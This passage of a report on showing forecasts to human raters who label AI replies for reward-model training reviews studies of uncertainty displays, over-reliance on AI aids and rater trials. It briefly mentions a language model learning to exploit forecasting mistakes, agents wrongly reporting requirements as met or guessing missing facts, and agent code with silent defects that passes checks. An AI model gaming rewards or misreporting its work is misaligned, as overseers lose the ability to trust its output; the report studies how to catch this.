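| 1,000 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% |

When raters see one run of each reply, they prefer A, the worse reply, 55% of the time, even if they have no outcome bias and make no mistakes. B often does slightly worse than A, because late finishes are common, while A occasionally does much worse than B, and the labels don't record the size of the loss. More labels would only bring the reward model closer to scoring A about 0.2 above B.

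With 100 runs, the right reply is more likely to come out ahead, but any single comparison is still unreliable. A designer can run the simulation 10,000 times and still show the result as a count out of 100. Exposing both replies to the same simulated faults at the new host should reduce the noise further, since bad luck then affects both. A forecaster that estimates the probability directly from records doesn't need repeated runs.

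Counts may not remove outcome bias entirely. Lewis and Simmons (2020) found in *Prospective Outcome Bias* that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high. They suggest that people judge a choice by the outcome they expect. Raters might then value a rise from 92 to 96 successful moves in 100 more than a rise from 12 to 16, although both changes save four owners from an outage.

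### Chance, sampling error and forecaster error

Three things stand between a preview and what will happen to one shop.

*Chance in the world* would remain even if the forecaster were perfect. If exactly 8% of such moves cause a long outage, nobody can tell this owner whether theirs will. The count "8 in 100" already expresses this kind of uncertainty.

*Sampling error* comes from running the simulation a limited number of times. If $\hat p$ is the share of $n$ runs with an outage, the Wilson interval, a standard 95% range for the share that endless runs would give, is

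$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} \qquad (z = 1.96)$$

For 8 outages in 100 runs, the range is about 4 to 15 in 100, and for 4 outages it is about 2 to 10. A similar calculation for the difference gives a range from 11 fewer outages with B to 3 more.

*Forecaster error* is the gap between what the simulation would show after endless runs and what happens to real shops. The Wilson interval doesn't cover it. In the invented records used earlier to check calibration, the forecaster gave each of 100 moves a 10% chance of a long outage, and 19 of them had one. With 10,000 runs, the sampling interval around that 10% would be 9.4% to 10.6%, while the range estimated from the records is about 13% to 28%.

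A range that reflects only sampling error, such as "9.4 to 10.6", would make a bad forecast look precise. Designers should run enough simulations to make sampling error negligible and leave it out of the preview. Any range that raters see should come from comparing forecasts with records of what happened. For example, the preview could show a corrected figure as "19 in 100 (probably between 13 and 28, judging by 100 past moves)".

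If the standard fixes the weights and the rater knows nothing beyond the forecast, the rater should choose by the best estimate and can ignore the range around it. B adds 15 late finishes, so it is better if it prevents more than 3 long outages in 100 on average. The best estimate is 4, so B is better. The range becomes useful when the rater knows something the forecaster missed, such as the shop's email, and has to decide how far to trust the forecast. A good display of uncertainty should therefore make raters rely less on unreliable forecasts than on reliable ones.

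### What stated uncertainty does to trust

Organisations that publish statistics often worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce trust in them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). Participants read about a figure, such as UK unemployment, presented alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement that it could be somewhat higher or lower. The table pools the four experiments and shows how each way of giving uncertainty compared with the figure alone, in standard deviations.

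| Effect on readers | Numerical range | Vague sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The figure seems more uncertain | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Readers noticed the range, but it barely affected their trust. The vague sentence reduced trust more, even though it contained less information. Adding only the word "estimated" or "around" had no detectable effect on how uncertain the figure seemed. In a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, a range around the unemployment rate also made it seem slightly less certain (3.56 against 3.31 on a seven-point scale) and had no significant effect on trust in the figure or the statisticians.

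Those figures described the present. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, also tested a forecast, which is closer to a preview. Some of their 2,309 British participants read that about 591 people a day were expected to die of COVID-19 in the coming week, with or without a range of 371 to 1,081. Although the range was wide, it had no significant effect on trust and didn't make the forecast seem more uncertain. A larger study, of 10,519 people in 12 countries, used a figure about the present. It found a small loss of trust in the number, of 0.15 points out of 7, but no significant loss of trust in its source.

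These results are reassuring for a statistics office but worrying for a preview designer, because raters ought to trust a forecast less when its range is very wide, and there is little sign that they would. In one of their experiments, van der Bles and colleagues halved and doubled the width of the range around the unemployment figure, and neither change significantly affected how uncertain people thought the figure was. They suggest readers had no context for telling a wide range from a narrow one. A preview could give raters some context by adding what the range means for the choice, for example "B is better by the standard over most of this range".

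People also react differently to ranges. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a reanalysis of several studies found that 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite. *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* cites health research in which ranges sometimes reduced understanding and made risks seem larger.

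### What it does to decisions

Results from weather research are more favourable. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes an experiment in which students managed a town's roads for 120 simulated winter days. Each day they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting was worth the cost whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%. Everyone saw a forecast temperature, and some groups also saw the chance of freezing or a recommendation about whether to salt. The results reported here are for the 150 students who began with the more accurate forecasts.

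| Added to the temperature | Average loss per decision, compared with the best choice | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance as a count ("20 out of 100 days like this") | $205 | 2.82 |
| Chance as a percentage | $223 | 2.58 |
| Recommendation | $293 | 2.21 |
| Nothing | $330 | 2.14 |

Both ways of stating the chance improved decisions and raised trust. The recommendation, which applied the 17% rule exactly, was not significantly better than the temperature alone. That supports leaving a recommendation out of a preview, though the students may not have believed the one they were given.

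The benefit depended on how accurate the early forecasts were. Another 134 students began with forecasts that were off by 6.5°F on average instead of 3.3°F, and the format made no significant difference to their decisions or trust, even after the forecasts improved. On days when the chance was close to the 17% threshold, students who saw percentages salted unnecessarily less often than those who saw only the temperature (10% against 30%), but they more often failed to salt when they should have (65% against 51%). Raters might similarly treat an 8% chance of a long outage as if it won't happen.

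Stating the chance raised trust here, while ranges slightly lowered it in the British experiments. This may be because the students learned the actual temperature every day. They could see that a bare forecast of 35°F was wrong most mornings, but no single morning could prove "20 out of 100" wrong. Readers of a news story don't get this feedback, and raters usually don't either, so the British results are probably the better guide to how raters would react.

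### Intervals, shaded icons and dots

Raters can also misread a range as showing a definite quantity rather than uncertainty. Joslyn and Savelli call this a *deterministic construal error* in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*. Weather maps often show a hurricane's possible paths as a cone that widens with time, and in one experiment people took the widening to mean that the damage would increase. Joslyn and Savelli point out that many studies miss such errors because they tell participants beforehand that the picture shows uncertainty.

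Intervals also encourage all-or-nothing thinking. Padilla, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Uncertainty Visualization*, report that people treat places inside a line on a hazard map as dangerous and places just outside it as safe. Experts make mistakes with intervals too, and long instructions don't eliminate these mistakes. A rater who sees "4 to 15" in a website preview might think it means outages of 4 to 15 hours, or a guarantee that no more than 15 owners in 100 will have an outage.

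An icon array can show a range of 4 to 15 by colouring 4 icons solidly and the next 11 in a paler shade. In *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array*, Recchia, Lawrence and Freeman (2021) gave 1,300 people a genetic report about cancer risk and tested three ways of showing the range: a paler shade, a gradual fade, and arrows at its ends. People's understanding of the main points did not differ significantly between the three. People who saw any of the arrays remembered the figures better than those who saw only text (3.75 against 3.15 out of 8).

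This is weak support for using icons to show uncertainty. The arrays had only eight icons each, nobody saw an array without a range, and Recchia and colleagues didn't measure how uncertain people thought the risk was. The arrows made breast cancer seem slightly more likely than text alone did. In an earlier interview, one person thought the paler figures were women who hadn't had treatment. A rater could similarly think paler icons meant shorter outages.

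Scattering the coloured icons across the array can show chance rather than forecaster error. Trevena and colleagues report that scattering conveys randomness and can make a risk feel more uncertain, but that people read grouped icons more accurately. For raters, accuracy seems more important than conveying randomness.

A *quantile dotplot* works well for quantities that can take many values, such as the day a move finishes. It divides the forecast into equally likely parts and draws a dot for each. With 20 dots, each stands for a 1 in 20 chance. This invented example matches the earlier counts of moves finished by Monday.

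| Day the move finishes | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday or Friday | ●●●●●●●●●●●●●●●● | |
| Saturday or Sunday | ●● | ●●●●●●● |
| Monday | ● | ●●●●●●●●● |
| Tuesday | ● | ●●● |
| Wednesday or later | | ● |

A rater can count four late dots for B and see that three of them are only a day late. Neither fact would be visible in an interval such as "Sunday to Tuesday". Joslyn and Savelli describe an experiment in which people combined readings from sensors that disagreed. Those who saw only single values tended to take a simple average, while those who saw the uncertainty gave more weight to the reliable sensors. Dotplots and probability curves worked better for this than intervals. Raters face a similar task when they weigh a forecast against their own knowledge.

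Graphics don't always beat plain numbers, though. In a shipping task that Joslyn and Savelli review, three kinds of chart showing the thickness of sea ice led to much the same decisions as a written probability. Two tornado studies compared maps coloured by probability with an ordinary warning. The maps made people more likely to protect themselves only where the chance of a tornado was above 50% or 60%, which is far higher than the chance of most website outages.

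### Matching the display to the forecast

| Forecast | Display |
|---|---|
| An outcome that is practically certain | One plain statement of what happens |
| The chance of an event, from a forecaster that matches the records | A count out of 100, without a range |
| The chance of an event, from a forecaster with errors of known size | The corrected count, with a range from the records and a sentence explaining it |
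| A date, duration or cost | A dotplot with 20 dots, or a count if only one cut-off matters |
| An outcome with no usable evidence | No number, and a short reason |

The last row needs a rule for when to leave out the number, because a forecaster will produce one for anything. It seems reasonable to leave it out if there are no comparable cases to check it against, or if the forecaster does no better on those cases than a constant guess. Suppose the new host opened last month, and three models put the chance of a long outage at 2%, 15% and 40%. Their average is 19%, but a rater who saw "19 in 100" couldn't tell it from the 19 in 100 that came from real moves. It would be more honest to show "Outages: no forecast, because this host has no record of past moves." Adding a vague warning to the 19 would be a poor compromise, because the rater would still have a baseless number in mind and wouldn't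 know how wrong it might be.

A harder case is when the forecaster has evidence about only one reply. If Reply A uses a well-known transfer tool and Reply B a new one, the outage row in the preview might show "8 in 100" for A and "unknown" for B. People generally prefer known risks to unknown ones, as Kerr and colleagues note, so raters would probably lean towards A even if the new tool were safer. Training on these labels would favour advice that the forecaster has data on. Developers can avoid this by leaving the outage row blank for both replies and explaining why, or by sending the comparison to a hosting engineer.

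## Keeping raters from anchoring on the preview

A rater can understand a preview perfectly and still give it too much weight. *Over-reliance* means following an aid when it is wrong, and so judging worse than without it. One cause is anchoring on the first number, and another is that agreeing with a forecast is quicker than checking it. The opposite mistake, *under-reliance*, means ignoring an aid that is right. Making raters suspicious of everything reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance, so a remedy has to be judged on both.

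### Evidence helps more safely than verdicts

The most relevant experiment is in Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). Crowdworkers judged whether single sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. Each of the 1,918 sentences had a reference answer from three trained fact-checkers. An AI assistant also checked each sentence 50 times. In each run, it split the sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority verdict.

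The assistant's verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of raters. Leaving those sentences to raters and the rest to the assistant gave 89.3% accuracy, better than either alone.

Jain and colleagues then divided a new round of raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of the assistant's output. The table covers the 280 difficult sentences.

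| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is a calculation from the other figures. Jain and colleagues give the drop as a regression coefficient, with p < 0.001.)

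Quotations were the only kind of help that raised raters' accuracy when the AI was right without lowering it when the AI was wrong. Search results without selected quotations made no difference. Adding a confidence score to the reasoning and verdicts didn't stop raters from following wrong verdicts, even though the scores were fairly accurate. Showing a verdict and a confidence score without reasoning also led raters to rely too much on the AI.

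One reason may be that a wrong verdict can come with sound quotations. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the final verdict was right, so the 64.0% doesn't measure how well raters cope with bad evidence.

The benefit also depended on the raters' experience. In a later round, when the same pool of raters had more practice, unaided accuracy on the difficult sentences had risen to 74.1%, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw everything, including the verdicts and confidence scores, did worse than those without help, at 70.0%. Practice may not fully explain the change, since less able raters could have dropped out.

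A count such as "8 in 100" falls between a quotation and a verdict, because it states a conclusion about outages but leaves the choice of reply to the rater. These results are therefore good evidence for leaving "B is better" out of a preview, but weaker evidence for showing the counts. A designer can make the preview more like evidence by adding a line about where the numbers come from, such as "From 500 past moves by small shops. Email: not forecast."

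### The break-even rule

An aid that sometimes misleads people can still be worth showing. Suppose it raises accuracy by $g$ points when it is right and lowers accuracy by $c$ points when it is wrong, and that it is right in a share $q$ of cases. It helps on average if

$$q\,g > (1-q)\,c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{c}{g+c}$$

An aid that adds 15 points when right and subtracts 20 when wrong must be right more than 57% of the time (20 divided by 35) to help on average. In the DeepMind experiment, showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdicts added about 15 points when the AI was right and subtracted about 16 when it was wrong, so the threshold was roughly 53%. The AI was right on 60.5% of the sentences, and raters gained 2.5 points on average, but that gain could easily be due to chance.

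A preview is "right" when its forecast favours the reply that is better by the stated standard. The share of right previews must be measured on replies the system writes now, because training favours replies that the forecaster misjudges. The gain $g$ shrinks as raters learn to do without the aid.

The rule applies to single labels, and an aid can pass it while making the majority view worse. Suppose five raters judge each of the 280 sentences independently, with the accuracies in the table. The majority would be right on 80% of the sentences without help and 86% with quotations, but only 75% with reasoning and verdicts, although individual raters do slightly better with verdicts than without help. When the AI is wrong, fewer than half of the raters who see its verdict answer correctly, so the majority is right even less often than a single rater. Real raters' mistakes overlap more than this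 calculation assumes, so the true figures would differ. But a reward model also learns what most raters prefer, so a designer should check separately whether most raters still choose well when the forecast is wrong.

### Numbers that nobody asked raters to use

A display can change which option people prefer even if it doesn't include a recommendation. In a driving-game experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, people compared two short routes. One group of 39 saw each route's total reward, another group of 43 saw its regret in the reinforcement-learning sense (the shortfall from the best possible driving), and a control group of 42 saw only the routes. Nobody told the first two groups to use the numbers, but in both groups preferences shifted towards the route favoured by the number shown (p < 0.01).

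Total reward and regret can rank two routes differently. Suppose each move loses 1 point and each coin earns 1. A three-move detour that collects two coins has a total reward of −1, while three moves straight towards the goal have a total of −3. But if the detour ends six moves further from the goal than the direct route, the driver who took it will finish 4 points behind. The detour has the higher total reward but also the higher regret, so the choice of number can decide which driver gets the better label.

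Displays are useful because training a reward model relies on an assumed rule for how people turn what they want into choices, and the model learns the wrong thing if people follow a different rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that rewards learned from the labels of groups that saw numbers led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned from the control group's labels, at almost every dataset size. A preview that shows the quantities in the written standard should likewise help raters apply that standard.

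If labels change after a developer adds a preview, the change alone doesn't show whether raters learned something or just followed the preview's numbers. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that in much current practice, developers mistake the effects of how they ask raters questions for human values. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing rating data, the majority's view of whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts.

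Even the wording of the question can affect raters' preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked nine people "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the participants' preferences moved slightly towards total reward. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to move people towards regret, but had no significant effect. In a version of the game that involved chance, a third question significantly moved people towards a different measure from the one the researchers intended. These groups were tiny, but the website example shows the risk. The answer to "Which reply leads to fewer problems?" would be Reply A, whose problems are fewer but more serious, while the answer to "Which reply is better by the standard?" would be Reply B under the five-to-one weighting.

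Training raters to apply a rule is more reliable than rewording the question. Ten people taught to judge routes by total reward did so, and another ten taught the same rule also applied it in a new game. People who learned the more complicated regret calculation applied it in the game they had practised but not in a new one, perhaps because they were tired. The five-to-one weighting seems simple enough to be worth practising in rater training.

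### When disagreeing takes more work

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when rejecting an AI's suggestion takes extra effort. They asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves to control the errors, but presented them as figures an AI had read from tables in company reports. Each person checked ten tables. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those had a wrong suggestion. Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, while the others only had to mark it.

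People who had to supply the correct figure marked fewer suggestions as wrong. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their accuracy was no lower, at 68% compared with 66% for the others. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for other factors.

That change probably makes training data worse, because missed errors all bias the data in the same direction, while mistaken rejections may not. A preview could create the same problem by asking for a written explanation only from raters who choose against the forecast. Designers should ask either all raters or none for an explanation. Beck and colleagues suggest instead having one group judge the suggestions and a second group correct those the first group rejects.

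Attitudes to AI also predicted performance among the 1,230 participants who had answered six questions about AI and automation a week or more before the task. Those with more favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate overall, even after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Sceptics, however, rejected more correct suggestions. Participants who hadn't taken the survey performed much like those who favoured AI, so an ordinary crowd of raters may lean towards trusting the AI.

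It is safer for a developer to recruit a mixed group of raters than to hire only sceptics, and to record their attitudes and check whether enthusiasts and sceptics respond differently to the same preview. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so people who distrust AI may differ in other ways that affect how they rate advice.

Bonuses for accuracy didn't help much. Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, which had no consistent effect. Jain and colleagues offered a much larger bonus, equal to an hour's pay, for reaching 80% accuracy. With this bonus, raters without help did better on the sentences that the AI got wrong (67.1%, against 61.4% without a bonus), but raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

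Seeing errors early didn't make people more careful either. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions all correct for some people and all wrong for others, and found no meaningful difference in how the two groups handled the rest. Starting raters with a few deliberately bad previews may therefore do little to make them more careful.

The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of those they could spot only by understanding the accounting rules. Raters would probably notice if a website preview gave 108 outages in 100 moves, but they would be much less likely to notice that the simulation wrongly assumed the transfer tool also copies email.

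### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | When the aid is wrong | When the aid is right | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge first, then see the aid | Less over-reliance | Raters also ignore more good advice | A second judgment, and raters may stick to their first |
| Evidence without a verdict | No measurable harm | Helps less experienced raters | More reading |
| Opposed cases | No measurable harm | No benefit in the one test here | Twice as much to read |
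| Forced reflection | Less over-reliance, but plenty left | Roughly the same or slightly less benefit | Effort, and people like it less |
| General warnings | Sometimes less over-reliance | Little effect or less use of good advice | Cheap, but people may stop noticing them |

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of making a judgment before seeing an AI's advice. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, with help from an AI that flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%. Eleven saw the flags from the start. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the flags.

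The flags influenced radiologists more when they saw them from the start. For those radiologists, crossing the 60% line raised the chance of reporting a finding by about 24 percentage points, compared with 11 points for those who judged first. On the findings with the clearest answers, judging first gave better accuracy when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and worse accuracy when it was right (94% against 96%). Overall accuracy hardly differed, at 90% and 91%. Judging first didn't take longer, though times varied so much between people that a small study could easily miss a difference.

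But raters who judge first can anchor on their own guess. The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI, even though the AI alone was more accurate than they were, at 94%. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) has similar evidence from a much smaller sample. In 206 trials where a person's first answer differed from the AI's, people were less likely to switch when they were more confident in their first answer (odds ratio 0.58), after accounting for whether each answer was right.

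The interface may have made this worse. The radiologists could keep a diagnosis by doing nothing but had to act to change it, and Beck and colleagues found that people make fewer corrections when correcting takes more work. A preview could avoid this by clearing the first answer and asking raters to choose again. This would add only one click, but nobody in these studies tested it.

Judging first doesn't eliminate over-reliance. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered difficult questions from a law school admission test, saw advice from an AI that was right half the time, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 36.0% to 46.1%, but it would have reached 62.1% if people had always chosen the right answer when either their first answer or the AI's was right. They also estimated how many beans were in a jar, but the AI gave bad advice often enough that it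 didn't make their estimates more accurate.

Some evidence also supports giving raters the facts of a case before any numbers. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, asked 289 people to estimate quantities such as the length of the Nile. A misleading number pulled estimates more strongly when it came before the background information than when it came after. The size of this effect is uncertain because the paper reports 0.52 standard deviations, but its own averages imply about 0.8.

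**Forced reflection.** Judging first is one of several ways to make people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three of them in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, suggested what to replace and explained why. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to either decide first, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

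| Condition | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Forced reflection (three versions combined) | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forced reflection more than tripled people's accuracy, but they still did far worse than they would have without the AI. They followed its wrong suggestions 48% of the time with forced reflection, compared with 64% when the suggestions appeared immediately. The three versions of forced reflection didn't differ significantly, so simply delaying the suggestion may work about as well as asking for a first judgment. That would matter to a designer who worries that raters will stick to their first guess.

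By a rough calculation from the table, the immediate suggestion added 32 points when the AI was right and subtracted 41 when it was wrong, so the AI had to be right more than about 56% of the time for the suggestion to help overall. With forced reflection, the gain was 27 points and the loss 22, which lowers that threshold to about 45%. The two do equally well when the AI is right 75% of the time. Forced reflection is therefore mainly a protection against less accurate predictions, and it is more useful when a forecaster is likely to get worse during training.

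People found the forced versions more complex, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from them. Both findings are a concern for raters who work for hours at a stretch. Later work is also mixed. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forced reflection made people follow automated advice more. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cautions that too much disruption can overload people and make them perform worse.

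A preview could show two forecasts, one favouring each reply. The closest test is a debate condition in the DeepMind study, in which raters saw one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. Over-reliance disappeared, but raters were no more accurate than without help (64.9% against 67.3%, a difference that could be chance). Jain and colleagues point out that they hadn't trained the assistant to argue both sides and that raters had twice as much text to read as in the next longest condition, so many may have ignored it.

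Two short forecasts would be easier to read than two arguments, but it makes more sense to show them only when forecasters working independently reach different conclusions. If a designer asks for one forecast in favour of each reply, raters will always see a disagreement, even when the evidence strongly favours one reply.

Bo and colleagues added a one-sentence warning to the AI's advice, reminding people to check it because the AI might lack information about their situation. On the law school questions, the warning made people better at telling good advice from bad but didn't significantly raise their accuracy. It didn't help with the beans. Two more elaborate methods, highlighting uncertain words and making people work out the answer from hints, mostly reduced reliance on good and bad advice alike. Bo and colleagues expect a constant disclaimer to lose its effect as people get used to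 it.

The DeepMind raters followed wrong verdicts despite several warnings, in the instructions and on the screen, that the assistant could be misleading. A warning may work better if it tells raters what to check, such as "Email: not forecast", instead of a general "This forecast may be wrong" that applies equally to every preview.

### A sequence for the website example

The best-supported choice is to leave out the verdict. Judging first comes next, provided that raters can change their minds easily. For the two website replies, the screens could run like this:

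| Screen | What the rater sees | What the rater does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The case | The owner's question, the known facts about the shop and the written standard | Confirms which weighting applies |
| 2. The replies | Both replies in random order, without a forecast | Notes the main risk in each reply, then makes a provisional choice |
| 3. The preview | The counts, where they come from and what they leave out, beside the rater's notes | Checks whether the forecast covers the risks in the notes |
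| 4. The final choice | The replies, preview and notes, with an empty rating scale | Chooses again and clicks one reason |

Suppose the owner hasn't mentioned a deadline, so one outage counts as much as five late finishes. On screen 2, a rater leans towards Reply A because it is quicker, but writes a note that the shop's email might not move with the website. Screen 3 shows the counts, which favour Reply B under that weighting, and lists email as not forecast. The note is still there as a reminder that the preview hasn't settled the email question, and waiting until Sunday gives the owner time to check. On screen 4, the rater chooses B.

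The notes record what the rater was thinking before seeing any numbers that could distract them. Keeping the notes on screen while hiding the provisional choice should preserve those ideas without encouraging the rater to defend their first answer. This combination is a reasonable guess from the studies above, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

The reasons on screen 4 could be "the forecast", "something the forecast leaves out" and "a problem with the reply itself". Each takes one click, so going against the forecast is no more work than following it. A designer can then see how often raters use their own knowledge, and can send cases where raters pick the second reason to a hosting engineer.

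Developers should train on the final choice and keep the provisional one for comparison. If screen 2 adds 20 seconds, it adds just over an hour to 200 comparisons, so a developer may want to drop it once it stops being useful. Experienced raters may also stop needing the preview. If their provisional choices fit the standard as well as their final ones do, the developer can remove screen 3 for them too.

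## Testing a preview before collecting labels with it

A developer who wants to use the four-screen sequence above should run a trial before collecting any training labels with it.

### A trial with three arms

The developer randomly assigns raters to three groups. All raters see the owner's question, the facts about the shop, the written standard and both replies.

| Arm | What raters do |
|---|---|
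| No preview | Choose, look at the replies again, then choose a second time |
| Preview first | See the preview together with the replies, then choose |
| Judgment first | Choose, see the preview, then choose again |

The no-preview group chooses twice because people sometimes correct a mistake just by looking again. Its second choices should be compared with the final choices in the judgment-first group, and its first choices with those in the preview-first group. Each rater should stay in one group, because someone who has seen outage counts for 20 website moves has a fair idea of the risk in the 21st, even without a preview.

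A hosting company's records of past moves are a good source of reference answers for the test items. Each answer should combine the standard with how often each outcome followed in similar cases. One shop's outcome isn't enough, because sensible moves sometimes fail. If there are too few similar cases, three hosting engineers can judge the pair separately, with plenty of time and without seeing the preview. If they disagree, the developer should leave that item out of the accuracy score.

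The forecast should favour the worse reply in about one trial item in five. The best source of these wrong forecasts is the forecaster's own past mistakes, because people spot invented slips, such as swapped digits, much more easily than errors of substance. The developer should tell raters that some forecasts are wrong, without saying which or how many. This is honest, and raters should believe the same in live use. However, raters will probably be less alert to wrong forecasts in live use if they are rarer there than in the trial.

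A trial should show wrong forecasts in random order, because placing blatant errors just before subtle ones could make raters look more careful than they are. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied people checking a coding agent's work. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true difference could be much smaller.

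### What to measure

| Measure | How to collect it |
|---|---|
| Comprehension | Ask what the preview shows, such as how many more late finishes B has |
| Accuracy of expectations | Ask how many of 100 similar shops would have a long outage, and compare the answer with records |
| Agreement with the reference | Count the final choices that match the reference answer |
| Accuracy by forecast | Report that count separately for right and wrong forecasts |
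| Change after the preview | Count wrong choices that became right, and right ones that became wrong |
| Time | Record the median time per comparison, including any second choice |
| Quality of the trained model | Train on labels from each arm and compare the results |

Comprehension questions should come after the final choice and on only a few items, since answering them may make raters read more carefully. Trevena and colleagues note that some decision aid trials tested whether people knew the numbers, while others tested whether they knew the gist in words. It makes sense to ask raters for both, because a rater who forgets whether the count was 8 or 9 but knows that A has more outages can still choose well.

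The developer needs to count changes from wrong to right separately from changes from right to wrong, because the total doesn't show whether the preview helped. If 12 choices in 100 go from wrong to right and 5 go from right to wrong, the preview has added a net 7 correct labels. If the two figures were reversed, the total would still be 17 changes, but the preview would have removed a net 7 correct labels.

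Measuring raters' accuracy separately for correct and incorrect forecasts gives the gain and the loss needed for the break-even rule in the previous section. The developer can then apply the trial's results to a forecaster that is wrong more or less often than the forecasts in the test were.

Testing the trained model takes longest and needs a further batch of labels, because the trial reuses the same few hundred items. The developer trains one reward model per arm and tests each on fresh comparisons with reference answers. Each arm should get the same number of rater hours. If a preview makes every comparison take 50% longer, its reward model gets two-thirds as many labels, and those labels have to be good enough to make up for the smaller number. The developer then trains a small language model against each reward model and asks engineers to judge its replies. Without this last step, nobody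 would notice if a language model had learned to exploit a forecasting mistake that was too rare to matter in the trial.

### Why confidence and satisfaction mislead

The list leaves out how confident raters feel and whether they like the preview, though these are the easiest questions to ask. Two 2026 studies of people checking AI agents suggest that the answers are weak evidence of accuracy.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the display that people use to check a web-browsing agent. The standard display lists the agent's steps with screenshots. The new one adds a list of the task's requirements, each with a tick, a question mark or a cross, and a list of assumptions the agent made. Both lists link to the relevant steps. Twelve employees of a large technology firm each checked eight answers, four with each display.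 Half of the answers were wrong.

| Result | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught one | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when they accepted a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

(The counts are calculations from the published averages.)

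People caught the same number of errors with both displays. They seemed to find errors faster with the new one, though the interval for that difference includes zero. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people rejected with the standard display but accepted with the new one. With only 48 judgments per display, the study couldn't have detected a gain of a few points, so it doesn't show that the new design is useless.

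The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the standard display, people were 1.4 points less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so low confidence was a useful warning. That gap disappeared with the new display, although each of the two averages for wrong answers comes from only 11 judgments. A developer who had asked only about confidence would have counted the rise in confidence as a success.

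Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed. They had filled in the list from the agent's own record, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. A preview with a tick beside "email still works" would carry the same risk if the information came from the system being judged.

Preferences are also hard to interpret. In an earlier round, 12 participants ranked the full list of steps last of four displays for overall preference but first for helping them check an answer. Yet in the first round, people using that display got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices. Most often the agent had guessed a child's price it couldn't find, and only half of those affected noticed.

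In a larger study, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people each complete six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it passed the provided checks but broke one of the task's requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

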